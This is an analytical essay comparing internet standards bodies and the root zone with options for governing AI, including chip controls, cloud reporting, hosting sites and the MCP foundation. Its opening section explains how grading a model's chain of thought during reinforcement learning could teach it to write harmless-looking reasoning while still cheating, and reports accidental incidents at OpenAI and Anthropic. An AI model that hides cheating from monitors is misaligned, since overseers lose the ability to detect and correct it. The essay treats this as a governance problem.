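A hypothetical IETF RFC for safe training might have a single rule, which forbids developers to show a model's chain of thought to the grader during reinforcement learning. The chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that many current models write out before they answer, and developers read it to catch a model that is planning to cheat. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, the model attempts many tasks, a second program called the grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. If the grader can read the chain of thought, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well while still cheating.

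Unlike a breach of this rule, a breach of TCP stalls the connection within seconds, so nobody has to inspect the faulty computer to learn that something is wrong with it.

*Architectural Principles of the Internet* (Carpenter, 1996) advised programmers to follow the specification strictly when sending and to tolerate faulty input when receiving, so a small error can go unnoticed for a long time. But a sender still gets no reply if the receiver throws away its packets. Carpenter also wanted several running implementations before anything became a standard, which is more than the IETF's written rules require. Engineers find the mistakes when they connect software from different makers. Two companies' training runs never have to connect to each other, so there is no such test for them.

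A breach of the training rule would be hard to notice from outside the company that developed the model. Users see the model's answers and, at most, some of its reasoning. Rival developers exchange nothing with the model that would fail if the rule were broken. An outside tester can give the finished model thousands of tasks, but an honest model and one that had learned to please its grader would both show harmless-looking reasoning. The developer's own staff are best placed to notice because they have the training records, though only if they think to look.

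Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes how OpenAI accidentally gave graders access to the chains of thought of some recent models during reinforcement learning. OpenAI discovered the mistake through an automated detection system it had built. The review adds that Anthropic made the same mistake in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* counts this as at least the second independent incident at Anthropic.

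OpenAI published an analysis of the consequences, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with it. This is a good example of a company checking itself and letting outsiders examine the result, but it also shows how much depends on the company. A developer without the detection system would have had nothing to publish, and one that broke the rule on purpose could have kept quiet.

OpenAI has since made such disclosures more regular. In September 2026 it introduced a voluntary scheme for reporting its models' misbehaviour in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports covering the previous six months. The scheme gives outsiders information they would otherwise lack, but OpenAI decides what to report.

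Better tests of finished models would narrow the gap. Wan and colleagues found that companies publish many evaluations, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them, and that only some companies let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorization. When a released model misbehaves in public, people can see that something went wrong, but they can't tell from the incident which part of the training caused it.

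The contrast in visibility is therefore strongest for rules about training and weaker for rules about what a finished model does. It is also weaker when AI is compared with RPKI or DNSSEC, because failure to adopt them is hard to see too. But both have spread slowly, so they are not an encouraging precedent for AI.

### Connection was a shared aim

The internet's designers were fairly clear about its purpose. Computer scientist David Clark's 1988 paper, *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, gives the top-level goal as an effective way to use existing networks together. In 1996, Carpenter wrote that "the goal is connectivity". Carpenter thought the internet's growth showed that connectivity was valuable in itself, and more valuable than any single application such as email or the web.

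Konstantinos Komaitis, who worked at the Internet Society for almost ten years, thinks AI lacks the kind of common ambition that the internet had. In *The Internet Had a North Star* (2026), Komaitis argues that democracies and autocracies have always fought over censorship and surveillance online, but they shared an ambition to connect networks. Governments have not settled whether AI is a source of economic growth, a scientific tool, a weapon or a commercial platform, so they can't agree whether to speed it up or restrain it. Komaitis was writing after the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. The United States and China sent representatives but were reluctant to make any collective commitment, and a campaigner quoted in the piece complained that some major frontier developers were absent.

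Komaitis used to be more hopeful about the comparison. *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance* (Komaitis, 2023) drew three lessons from the internet: involve many kinds of participants, include poorer countries from the start, and give civil society a voice. The 2026 article still supports all three, but adds that the participants want different things, a problem that wider participation may not solve.

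Komaitis is right about the disagreement, but it probably explains less than the article suggests. The governments that backed OSI also wanted connected networks, but they chose a different protocol. Nearly everyone would like the domain name system to return genuine answers, yet most domain owners haven't adopted DNSSEC. Connection was such an effective aim because each network that followed the protocol got connection for itself. Every AI developer could want to avoid a disaster and still find that its own precautions cost it money and mostly protected other people. A common aim would make it easier to found a steward, but getting developers to follow one would still require some way to reward them for caution.

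### Public money and little sense of danger

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with the internet, nuclear technology, encryption and genetic engineering. The US government paid for the internet's early research and was an important first customer. It then left most technical decisions to the engineers, who came from an academic culture of sharing ideas. The National Science Foundation ran the main long-distance network until 1995, when private companies took over.

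AI resembles the internet in some ways. Both are intangible products, civilian uses drove most of their development, and public bodies were not leading their governance when Vermeer was writing. Vermeer sees danger as the key difference. The internet's founders worried about privacy and information security but saw no overt threat to human safety or national security, whereas discussion of AI has included such threats from the beginning.

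Vermeer concludes that internet governance is a useful model for AI only if AI poses minimal risks. If AI could do serious, widespread harm, and needs large resources and physical equipment that governments can monitor, nuclear governance is the better model. Vermeer also suspects that an international race may be the biggest source of risk, so anyone who proposes the internet's model would have to explain how it would work when competitors and adversaries don't share its norms of openness.

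How dangerous a technology seems matters a great deal to its steward, as one of Vermeer's examples shows. The IETF once refused a US government request to change its protocols to make lawful interception of communications easier. The government tolerated the refusal and found other means of control. It is hard to imagine any government being as patient with a private body that refused to act on an AI model the government considered a threat to the country.

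As Vermeer recognises, the internet seemed harmless at first partly because people did not yet know what harms it would cause. A new technology is easy to change while its harms are hard to foresee, but by the time they are obvious, it is hard to change (the Collingridge dilemma). The IETF was lucky to establish itself before most governments thought its work worth fighting over, whereas an AI steward would have to start with governments already paying attention.

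### The case for an "IETF for AI"

Some of the internet's engineers think AI should copy its institutions anyway. Mallik Tatipamula, a technology executive at Ericsson, and Vint Cerf, who co-wrote the 1974 paper that set out TCP/IP and now works at Google, argued for this in *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, a 2025 article in Communications of the ACM. They see AI breaking up into incompatible systems, much as networking was divided between TCP/IP, OSI and other designs. They propose a simple common layer through which models, agents and tools from different companies can communicate, and an open body modeled on the IETF to write its standards. Neutral registries, like those for domain names and IP addresses, would track model identifiers and agent IDs.

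They draw several other lessons from the internet. Stable boundaries between layers would let companies improve one part of a system without rebuilding the others. New models should be able to join existing systems gradually, as new networks joined the internet. People around the world were willing to trust TCP/IP because no single company or government controls it, whereas a handful of companies control today's AI.

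This is a good case for common standards wherever AI systems from different companies have to work together. A business whose agents can't communicate with its suppliers' agents will lose orders, so it has the same reason to adopt the standard as a network has in the first game. But such standards don't ensure that agents are trained safely, since a recklessly trained agent can still have a valid ID and send correctly formatted messages.

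Tatipamula and Cerf come closest to discussing safety when they write about resilience. They want AI to have something like TCP's ability to recover lost packets, with backup agents that take over when one fails. This would help with occasional errors. It would help much less if the backup were a copy of the same model, because both would have the same fault.

A body that began with message formats might gradually take on safety as well. ICANN did something similar when it added anti-abuse duties to its contracts, but it had leverage because registrars needed those contracts to stay in business. An AI developer can use a published message format for free and ignore the same body's advice on training. An "IETF for AI" could therefore do everything its proponents ask of it and still have no authority over how companies build frontier models.

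### Developers already share a lot

AI companies share designs and tools. Most large language models are based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Many developers use PyTorch, and competing companies have adopted MCP. No law or powerful steward made them adopt these tools. They did so because free tools that work save everyone time. TCP/IP spread partly for the same reason.

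These tools are much easier to abandon than TCP/IP, however. Wan and colleagues note that model architectures have moved away from the plain transformer, and six of the companies they scored don't disclose enough for anyone to judge how far. In September 2026, TechCrunch relayed a report from The Information that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the sequential reasoning of most such models (quoted in Slashdot, *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts*, 2026). OpenAI could make such a change without its competitors' agreement.

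Sharing tools does little for safety by itself, because a developer can use PyTorch for a careful training run or a reckless one. AI companies' use of shared tools does show that they will accept common technology when it is useful to them, but it doesn't give a steward any influence over what they do with it.

### Open models are only months behind

The word "proprietary" is the weakest part of the argument. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, scored 337 on the index that Raschka used, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the overall lag at about four months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer one for hacking skills. These figures compare only public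 models, and the leading companies may have had stronger private ones for some time.

Even so, a company's secrets seem to give it a lead of only months. That is a problem for any plan that relies on an agreement among a few closed companies, because developers outside the agreement would soon offer models nearly as strong.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't make its training public knowledge. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. DeepSeek and Alibaba also score low on the Transparency Index. Outsiders can test a downloaded model as much as they like and study its internal workings, which makes some faults easier to find,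 but they can't watch the training.

Open weights make the steward's problem worse in one respect. Mark Datysgeld, replying to McElroy on CircleID, pointed out that people can copy a model's weights, retrain it, run it independently and "route around policy choices". Someone who does this depends on other developers even less than OpenAI does. The argument would still hold if trade secrecy ended, because it rests on a model's ability to work alone.

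### Customers and insurers might insist

The most serious objection is that someone with money could make caution profitable. The payment card industry got online shops to use HTTPS long before most other sites adopted it, and large buyers of AI could make similar demands.

Business customers already seem to have some effect. The three most transparent companies on the Index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Stanford CRFM found that the four business-focused companies earned, on average, about five times as many points as the others for disclosing what went into their models. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 26% named security, privacy or compliance as an obstacle. Mozilla also says closed models have the advantage of usually coming with paperwork for SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects data, and HIPAA, the American health privacy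 law. Suppliers will evidently accept common checks if they would otherwise lose sales.

But these checks protect the buyer. A hospital needs to know that its patients' records are safe, but it has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the same model could help a stranger build a weapon. The Index scores also don't show that customers can hold frontier developers to a standard. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs don't make the strongest models, and Amazon, the fourth business-focused company, scored zero for information about its model. A developer whose model is widely wanted can also refuse a customer's demands more easily than a small shop could refuse the card companies.

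Insurers would have a better reason to care about harm to outsiders. An insurer that had to pay the victims of a developer's model would want evidence that the model was safe, and could charge more without it. The developer would then bear some of the cost of that harm, which it doesn't in the second game. Courts or legislators would first have to make developers liable, so the pressure wouldn't be purely voluntary. The losses would also have to be small enough for an insurer to survive, which rules out the worst catastrophes. And the insurer would need a test that predicts harm reasonably well, because it can't sensibly price a training fault that nobody outside the company can detect.

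## Does AI have anything like the internet's root?

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the root zone. A government can keep advanced chips from a developer, and a website can remove a model it hosts, but a model doesn't have to look anything up in a shared list before it runs.

The root zone coordinates the internet's names because there can be only one, a single body maintains it, and network operators gain by consulting it. An operator that abandons it mostly hurts its own customers, so ICANN doesn't need to police anyone. In the CircleID exchange with McElroy, Mark Datysgeld doubts that AI will ever have such a chokepoint, but thinks governments can still apply pressure through the supply of computing power, the main distribution platforms and compliance rules.

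The most likely candidates for an AI equivalent of the internet's root are chips, the cloud accounts developers use to rent them, the sites that host downloadable models, and government registers of models.

### Chips come from very few companies

Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a large training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations, which regulators have used as a threshold for extra scrutiny, would therefore need about 32,000 H100s for 90 days and would be hard to carry out in secret.

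The chips are also hard to get from anyone else. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading chips, and Nvidia designs most of those used for AI. Haydn Belfield (2024) compares this with nuclear technology in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Each item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. The most advanced AI chips are also fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls on them could leave nearly all of the chip trade alone.

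The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington still allows Nvidia's H200 into China case by case, though Nvidia has stopped selling it there. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield proposes a system for governing AI through access to chips. Within each country, developers whose training runs passed a compute threshold would have to notify the government and assess the risks beforehand, protect the weights, accept audits of their data centres, and eventually pass independent tests before release. An international agency would align these national rules. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would export advanced chips only to countries that met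 the agency's standards. A country could not comply once, stockpile chips and leave, because each generation of chips is out of date within a few years. A partnership of companies and governments, led by the United States, could also take over frontier training.

The agreement would start with a register of advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique ID, and manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer from manufacture to disposal. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin with. Auditors would later make random checks, and the last recorded holder would have to account for any missing chip.

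A chip register would resemble the regional registries' record of who holds which IP address, but chip owners would have less reason to keep it accurate. If two networks announce the same address, some of their traffic goes to the wrong network, so both want the record to be right. A chip calculates just as well with a duplicate ID or none, and the buyer of a smuggled chip is better off if the register's operator never finds out. The register would mainly serve governments that want to know where the chips are.

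Honest chip owners might gain a little from Belfield's register, which is still a proposal. NVIDIA already has a service that confirms cryptographically that one of its chips is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. That would be useful to second-hand buyers and to banks that accept chips as security for loans, but NVIDIA can offer it for its own chips without a common register.

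### Checking where a chip is

The nearest thing to it in Congress is the Chip Security Act, which a bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a way of telling whether an exported chip has gone somewhere it shouldn't. The department could choose periodic inspections or location signals, among other methods. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly points out that smugglers can hide the evidence if they know when the inspectors are coming, a problem that Belfield's random audits would avoid.

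A location check can use the time a signal takes to travel. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a challenge that only one particular chip can answer, and the answer arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is within about 200 kilometres. A slow answer proves much less, because a congested network also causes delay. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software combines signal delay with data from the server and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

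Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted that the software was optional when Nvidia first described it. Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it. This is the closest AI has come to ICANN's contracts with registrars, because a private supplier used its customers' need for its product to impose a duty that mostly benefits other people. But Nvidia acted three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced a Senate committee about smuggling, so the threat of legislation was probably a major reason. The duty also covers only a chip's location, and a chip in an approved data centre can still train a dangerous model.

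On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. None of the three had become law by 4 December. An advocate quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the measures under discussion would pass.

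Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, plans a further-reaching bill for 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the licence must be checked before the chip could connect. Nvidia's representatives told Foster privately that they could build the tracking required by the current bill, although their trade association had called that tracking "potentially infeasible". They have not confirmed this publicly.

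A licence check would work somewhat like a root lookup, because the chip would need an answer from a list. But the chip would need that answer only because someone had added a lock to it. A country that made its own chips could leave the lock out, and foreign buyers would have good reason to prefer those chips if an American official could switch off their data centres.

### Better training methods would weaken control over chips

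Belfield says the case for governing AI through compute would be much weaker if training methods improved greatly or developers learned to spread a training run over many distant sites. Compute is only a stand-in for what a model can do, and the relation between the two keeps changing.

Suppose better methods cut the computation needed to train a given model by two thirds every year. A model that takes 32,000 H100s today would take about 3,600 in two years, and its training would fall well below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Regulators could lower the threshold, but it would then cover more and more developers. Belfield prefers raising it over time so that it covers only the few largest systems, but then abilities worth regulating today would later go unregulated.

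The amount of hardware also matters. Belfield thought that by 2030 the largest training run could use 10,000 times as much computation as OpenAI's GPT-4 did, on the equivalent of tens of millions of H100s. If smugglers diverted a constant 1% of the chip supply as it grew to meet that demand, the number of smuggled chips would grow just as fast.

Such growth would partly support Belfield's view. If the largest training runs keep getting larger, control over chips can still slow down whoever wants to build the next leading model, even after it no longer limits access to older abilities. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes Chinese AI companies trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad because they fear tighter rules, which suggests that chips still constrain them. Yet after four years of controls, the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, was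 only about three months behind the best public closed one. Smuggling, which Huang acknowledged at the Senate hearing, may partly explain why the gap was so small. Either way, the controls so far seem more able to delay developers than to stop them.

### Cloud accounts

A cloud company knows who is paying, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, so it can hardly overlook a job that runs on thousands of connected chips for weeks. A government can therefore require cloud companies to check their customers' identities and report the largest jobs, much as banks do with large transfers.

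When Belfield was writing in 2024, the United States was introducing requirements to report large data centres, frontier training runs and large foreign cloud jobs. These stemmed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. American cloud policy has since focused on keeping Chinese companies from using American chips. The Commerce Department has a new rule on remote access to AI servers, which Martin says concerns countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA to introduce Fleet Intelligence in 2025 to verify the location* (2026), and Nvidia plans to apply it worldwide. A bill called the Remote Access Security Act would help the department stop Chinese firms from renting chips overseas. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act also covers remote access, but neither bill is law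 yet.

A customer can try to split a job between several cloud companies, though this slows training because the chips have to exchange data constantly. The larger gap is that a developer with its own data centres has no cloud company to check on it. Google trains its models in its own data centres on chips it designs, and Meta and xAI have built their own sites. A government can require data centre owners to file the reports instead, but a developer that owns its data centre would then be reporting on itself.

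Belfield describes a possible remedy, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was busy, but not what it was computing. Developers would have little reason to give the auditor access unless the law or their chip supplier required it.

Cloud companies would also make poor neutral stewards. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent chips to AI developers but also sell their own models, so a developer might reasonably object to a competitor deciding whether its training run was safe enough to continue.

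### Model-hosting sites

Hugging Face, an American company, runs the best-known site for downloading open-weight models. The site comes closer to voluntary coordination than the chip controls do. Developers post their models there to reach users, who come because the models are there. Hugging Face could require a published safety test for listing, and many developers who wanted an audience would probably agree.

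A site that hosts an AI model mostly loses control of it after the first download. Browsers consult the domain name system repeatedly, so if ICANN deleted a domain from the root, saved copies of the entry would expire within about two days and the name would stop working. But someone who has a copy of a model's weights never needs the hosting site again. In 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had put the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but it could not recall the copies.

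A site can try to block new uploads of a banned model by comparing each file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, with the banned file's. But changing one weight slightly gives the file a different hash and barely affects the model's behaviour. Removing a model still puts off casual users, and it can achieve much more if done before many people have downloaded the model.

Datysgeld points out that an ordinary graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory can already run open models capable of many legal and illegal tasks. The largest open-weight models need far more hardware, so removing one from the main hosting sites and restricting chips could keep it from some people. Neither measure would stop a group that already had the weights and a suitable server from running the model. Hosting sites also have no control over the strongest models, which are closed.

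### Government registers

Some governments keep lists of models or require developers to file information about them. Since August 2023, China has required public generative AI services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration. The EU's AI Act has required developers since August 2025 to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations of training compute. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model and to tell the state about serious safety incidents, but it doesn't create a register.

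Filing can do a lot of good, because it lets a regulator ask questions and impose fines, but it has no technical effect on the model. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of what Belfield considered the emerging standard, and OpenAI's GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵, falls between the two. One government could therefore list a model that another ignored, and the model's users wouldn't notice, whereas internet users would notice if two root zones disagreed. Developers file to avoid a penalty or stay in a market, so they don't have that incentive where the law doesn't apply.

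Shared names for model versions might attract voluntary users. Companies often update a model without changing its name, so a tester in London and a regulator in Brussels may be discussing different versions without knowing it. A neutral body could give each version a unique identifier, as Tatipamula and Cerf propose, and testers would benefit from using it. (Agents also need identities, but so that they can recognise one another.) The body would be a coordinator in the same sense as IANA, though a model would still run if its developer ignored the identifiers.

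### Coordinator or enforcer?

A hosting site or a list of model versions could support a modest coordinator that helped people find and compare models but could not stop a dangerous one. Chips could support a much stronger body, and checks on cloud computing could extend its reach to companies that rent chips. That body would be an enforcer, and developers would obey it because governments could cut off their chip supply.

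A chip authority would also have to be willing to refuse chips, or it could not enforce its rules. ICANN avoided using its power this way when it refused to delete .ru. Belfield concedes that each refusal encourages smuggling, more efficient training methods and home-grown chip industries, but replies that a country could regain access by accepting the safeguards. That might persuade a government that wants to buy chips more than it wants to make them, but China has been trying for years to do without American suppliers.

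## Who looks after the protocols that connect AI agents?

AI companies depend on one another when their agents have to work with other companies' software, so they set up a shared steward for this in about a year. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The most widely used agent protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), came out in November 2024 and moved to a shared foundation in December 2025. That foundation is a full technical steward, but eight companies control it far more tightly than any company controls the IETF.

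### How an agent uses a tool

A model on its own only produces text. If it can't reach someone's calendar, it can list the steps for booking a meeting, but the user has to carry them out and becomes the model's hands, in the words of the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*. With MCP, a request to book a meeting on Thursday works roughly like this:

1. The chatbot app contacts the calendar's MCP server, a small program that offers the calendar's functions to AI applications, and asks which versions and features it supports.
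2. The server sends back a list of tools, such as "find free time" and "create event", with a description of each and the information it needs.
3. The app shows the model this list along with the user's request. The model chooses a tool and writes out a call to it in the standard format, with Thursday's date filled in.
4. The app sends the call to the server, ideally after checking that the user allows it.
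5. The server looks in the calendar and returns the free times. The app passes them to the model, which can then call the next tool.

The model never touches the calendar directly, so both the app and the server can refuse a call.

Without a shared format, each AI app may need a separate connector for every service. Ten apps and 100 services could need 1,000 connectors. With MCP, each app and each service needs one piece of software, or 110 in all.

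Agent2Agent (A2A), which came from Google, connects agents to each other. An agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. A shop's purchasing agent could read a delivery company's card, hand over a job and receive the result, without anyone writing software for that pair. Since version 1.0, released in March 2026, a card can carry a cryptographic signature, so the agent reading it can check who issued it.

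### From Anthropic to the Linux Foundation

Anthropic first built MCP for its own teams. OpenAI, its closest rival, adopted the protocol in March 2025, four months after the public release. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). The AAIF is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after widely used open-source software. OpenAI also contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, to the AAIF, and the payments company Block contributed goose, a program for running agents.

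A2A followed a similar path. Google launched it in April 2025 and soon donated it to the Linux Foundation. IBM merged a competing protocol into it that August, and it moved to the AAIF a year later (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026).

Adoption has been very fast. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) counted more than 10,000 published MCP servers at its launch. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 "potential" servers in February 2026, and note that the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of hosts. The two MCP counts measure different things, so they don't show sevenfold growth in two months. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's software kits had more than 400 million downloads a month by July 2026, a fourfold increase that year. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so the number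 of developers is much smaller.

More than 150 organisations supported A2A by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026). Some of them are Chinese. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF)'s *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant and other companies' apps, and that Tencent is connecting WeChat to phone assistants in the same way. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) lists Alibaba among the 57 new members that brought the AAIF to 247 organisations.

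These companies adopted the protocols for the same reason networks adopted TCP/IP. A calendar company that writes one MCP server can reach the users of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and each additional app that supports MCP makes the server more useful.

The maintainers have also managed to change MCP since it became popular. The July 2026 version dropped the continuous session between app and server, so each request now carries everything the server needs to handle it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* describes suppliers shipping support within days. The internet's move to IPv6 has been far slower, but MCP was easier to change because a few companies both write the specification and own the most popular apps that use it.

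### Eight companies at the top

Bucknall and colleagues made the first thorough study of who controls MCP since Anthropic gave it away. They read the AAIF's charter and membership tiers, and the published rules of MCP and the AAIF's technical committee. They compared these with the rules of the IETF and of two other Linux Foundation bodies, the PyTorch Foundation and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which looks after software for running cloud services.

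The AAIF sells membership in tiers. The charter allows at most eight platinum members, and the same eight have held those places since the launch: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists a platinum place at $350,000 and marks it "Not Available". Gold membership costs $200,000, and silver costs $5,000 to $75,000 depending on the company's size. Universities, non-profits and government bodies can join for free as associates but can't vote.

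Each tier's seats on the governing board, which controls the budget and reviews new projects, compare as follows.

| Tier | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | One per member, at most eight members | One per member | One per member |
| Gold | One in total | One per five members, up to three | One per three members |
| Silver | None | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to three |
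| Others | None | Chairs of two technical bodies and two elected developers | One associate member and one technical representative |

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) started with 18 gold members. The CNCF's formula would have given them three governing board seats, and PyTorch's would have given them six. Instead they share one, which Shopify holds, according to the AAIF's *Governing Board*. Each platinum member appoints one person to the technical committee, which has no other members.

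The charter also sets a three-year "startup period", during which any platinum member that has contributed a project can veto charter changes, new policies, new projects and any increase in the number of platinum places. Bucknall and colleagues name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this veto. They found no such period at the other two foundations.

MCP has its own leaders below the foundation. Two lead maintainers hold their posts for life and can veto any decision. They also appoint and remove the six core maintainers, who steer the specification. MCP's governance rules reserve no seats for companies, and people keep their positions if they change employer, but all eight maintainers worked for platinum members of the foundation when Bucknall and colleagues checked. One lead maintainer also chaired the foundation's technical committee, a core maintainer co-chaired it, and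 another core maintainer sat on both the committee and the governing board.

Unlike IETF participants, who can petition to recall a leader, MCP contributors have no way to start a recall. Only the lead maintainers can propose a change to the governance rules. The Linux Foundation's project company and two thirds of the core maintainers must then approve it, but this is a weak check because the lead maintainers choose the people who vote.

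### Is the IETF really more open?

Bucknall and colleagues concede that the IETF is less open in practice than in principle. They cite an analysis in which the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of RFC drafts from 2010 to 2019. Big technology companies pay people to work on standards full-time, and critics complain that a confrontational style drives out non-profit groups. The IETF's few thousand participants also hardly represent the billions of users they write rules for.

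But an IETF draft's author doesn't decide whether it is approved. Even a prolific author from Google has to answer a stranger's objection before the chair can declare rough consensus, and doesn't appoint the chair's superiors. The figures show that a minority does much of the IETF's work, but not that it has the formal powers MCP gives two people.

The AAIF's differences from the CNCF and PyTorch are harder to excuse than its differences from the IETF. The IETF grew out of publicly funded research over decades, so a young commercial foundation has some excuse for looking different. But the CNCF and PyTorch foundations have the same parent as the AAIF and many of the same kinds of members. The AAIF's founders had both models available and chose tighter control. The other two foundations give smaller companies more seats. PyTorch has a lead maintainer with final authority, as MCP does, but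 a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person.

Bucknall and colleagues worry that lead maintainers could abuse this power, for instance by favouring their employer's products or declining to add a security feature that their employer didn't want. They don't accuse anyone of having done so, and they don't want the AAIF to copy the IETF exactly.

### Does central control make MCP safer?

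Model Context Protocol's *Contributor Ladder* limits the number of core maintainers to keep a "coherent technical vision" as the project grows. The history of OSI gives this argument some weight, since its committees had to satisfy so many interests that the standards became too complicated to implement easily. Bucknall and colleagues add that a small leadership could push through security measures that a looser community would argue about for years.

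MCP's security record is mixed so far. One study tested publicly reachable MCP servers that ask for authorisation and found that 96.6% had a flaw in how they registered the apps that connect to them. The registration method required expertise that many server developers didn't have. In November 2025 the maintainers moved to a simpler method, which is the sort of quick correction that central control is supposed to allow. But they kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would keep working.

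In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that MCP's official kits could run unwanted commands when starting a server on the user's own machine, if an attacker had altered the app's settings. It proposed that apps start only verified servers. Anthropic replied that this was not a flaw in MCP, because MCP is designed to run with trusted settings, which app developers are responsible for protecting. OX's proposed fix would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its author updated it.

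Anthropic's answer is defensible as a design choice, but it leaves the security work to thousands of app developers, some of whom will get it wrong. MCP was only 17 months old, and a security change already meant breaking a great deal of other people's software. Central control may help if the people in charge are willing to cause that disruption, but it doesn't make them willing. Bucknall and colleagues don't claim to have measured whether MCP is less secure than it should be.

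The MCP specification has an open licence, so anyone who dislikes these arrangements can copy it and start a rival. The rival would have to attract the companies that already back MCP.

### Governments and standards bodies arrive second

The American standards institute, NIST, has decided to work with the industry's protocols rather than write its own. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February, offers voluntary guidelines, support for open protocols, and research on how agents can prove their identity. Its aims also include "cementing U.S. dominance", which would make it harder for NIST to persuade Chinese companies that it is a neutral steward.

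Work on agent identity is the most advanced. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks basic questions, such as whether an agent should have a permanent identity or a new one for each task, and how to cancel its credentials. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew over 600 formal responses, and NIST plans a project to demonstrate solutions. On 27 October 2026 NIST published a set of design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), but it had no finished standard by late 2026.

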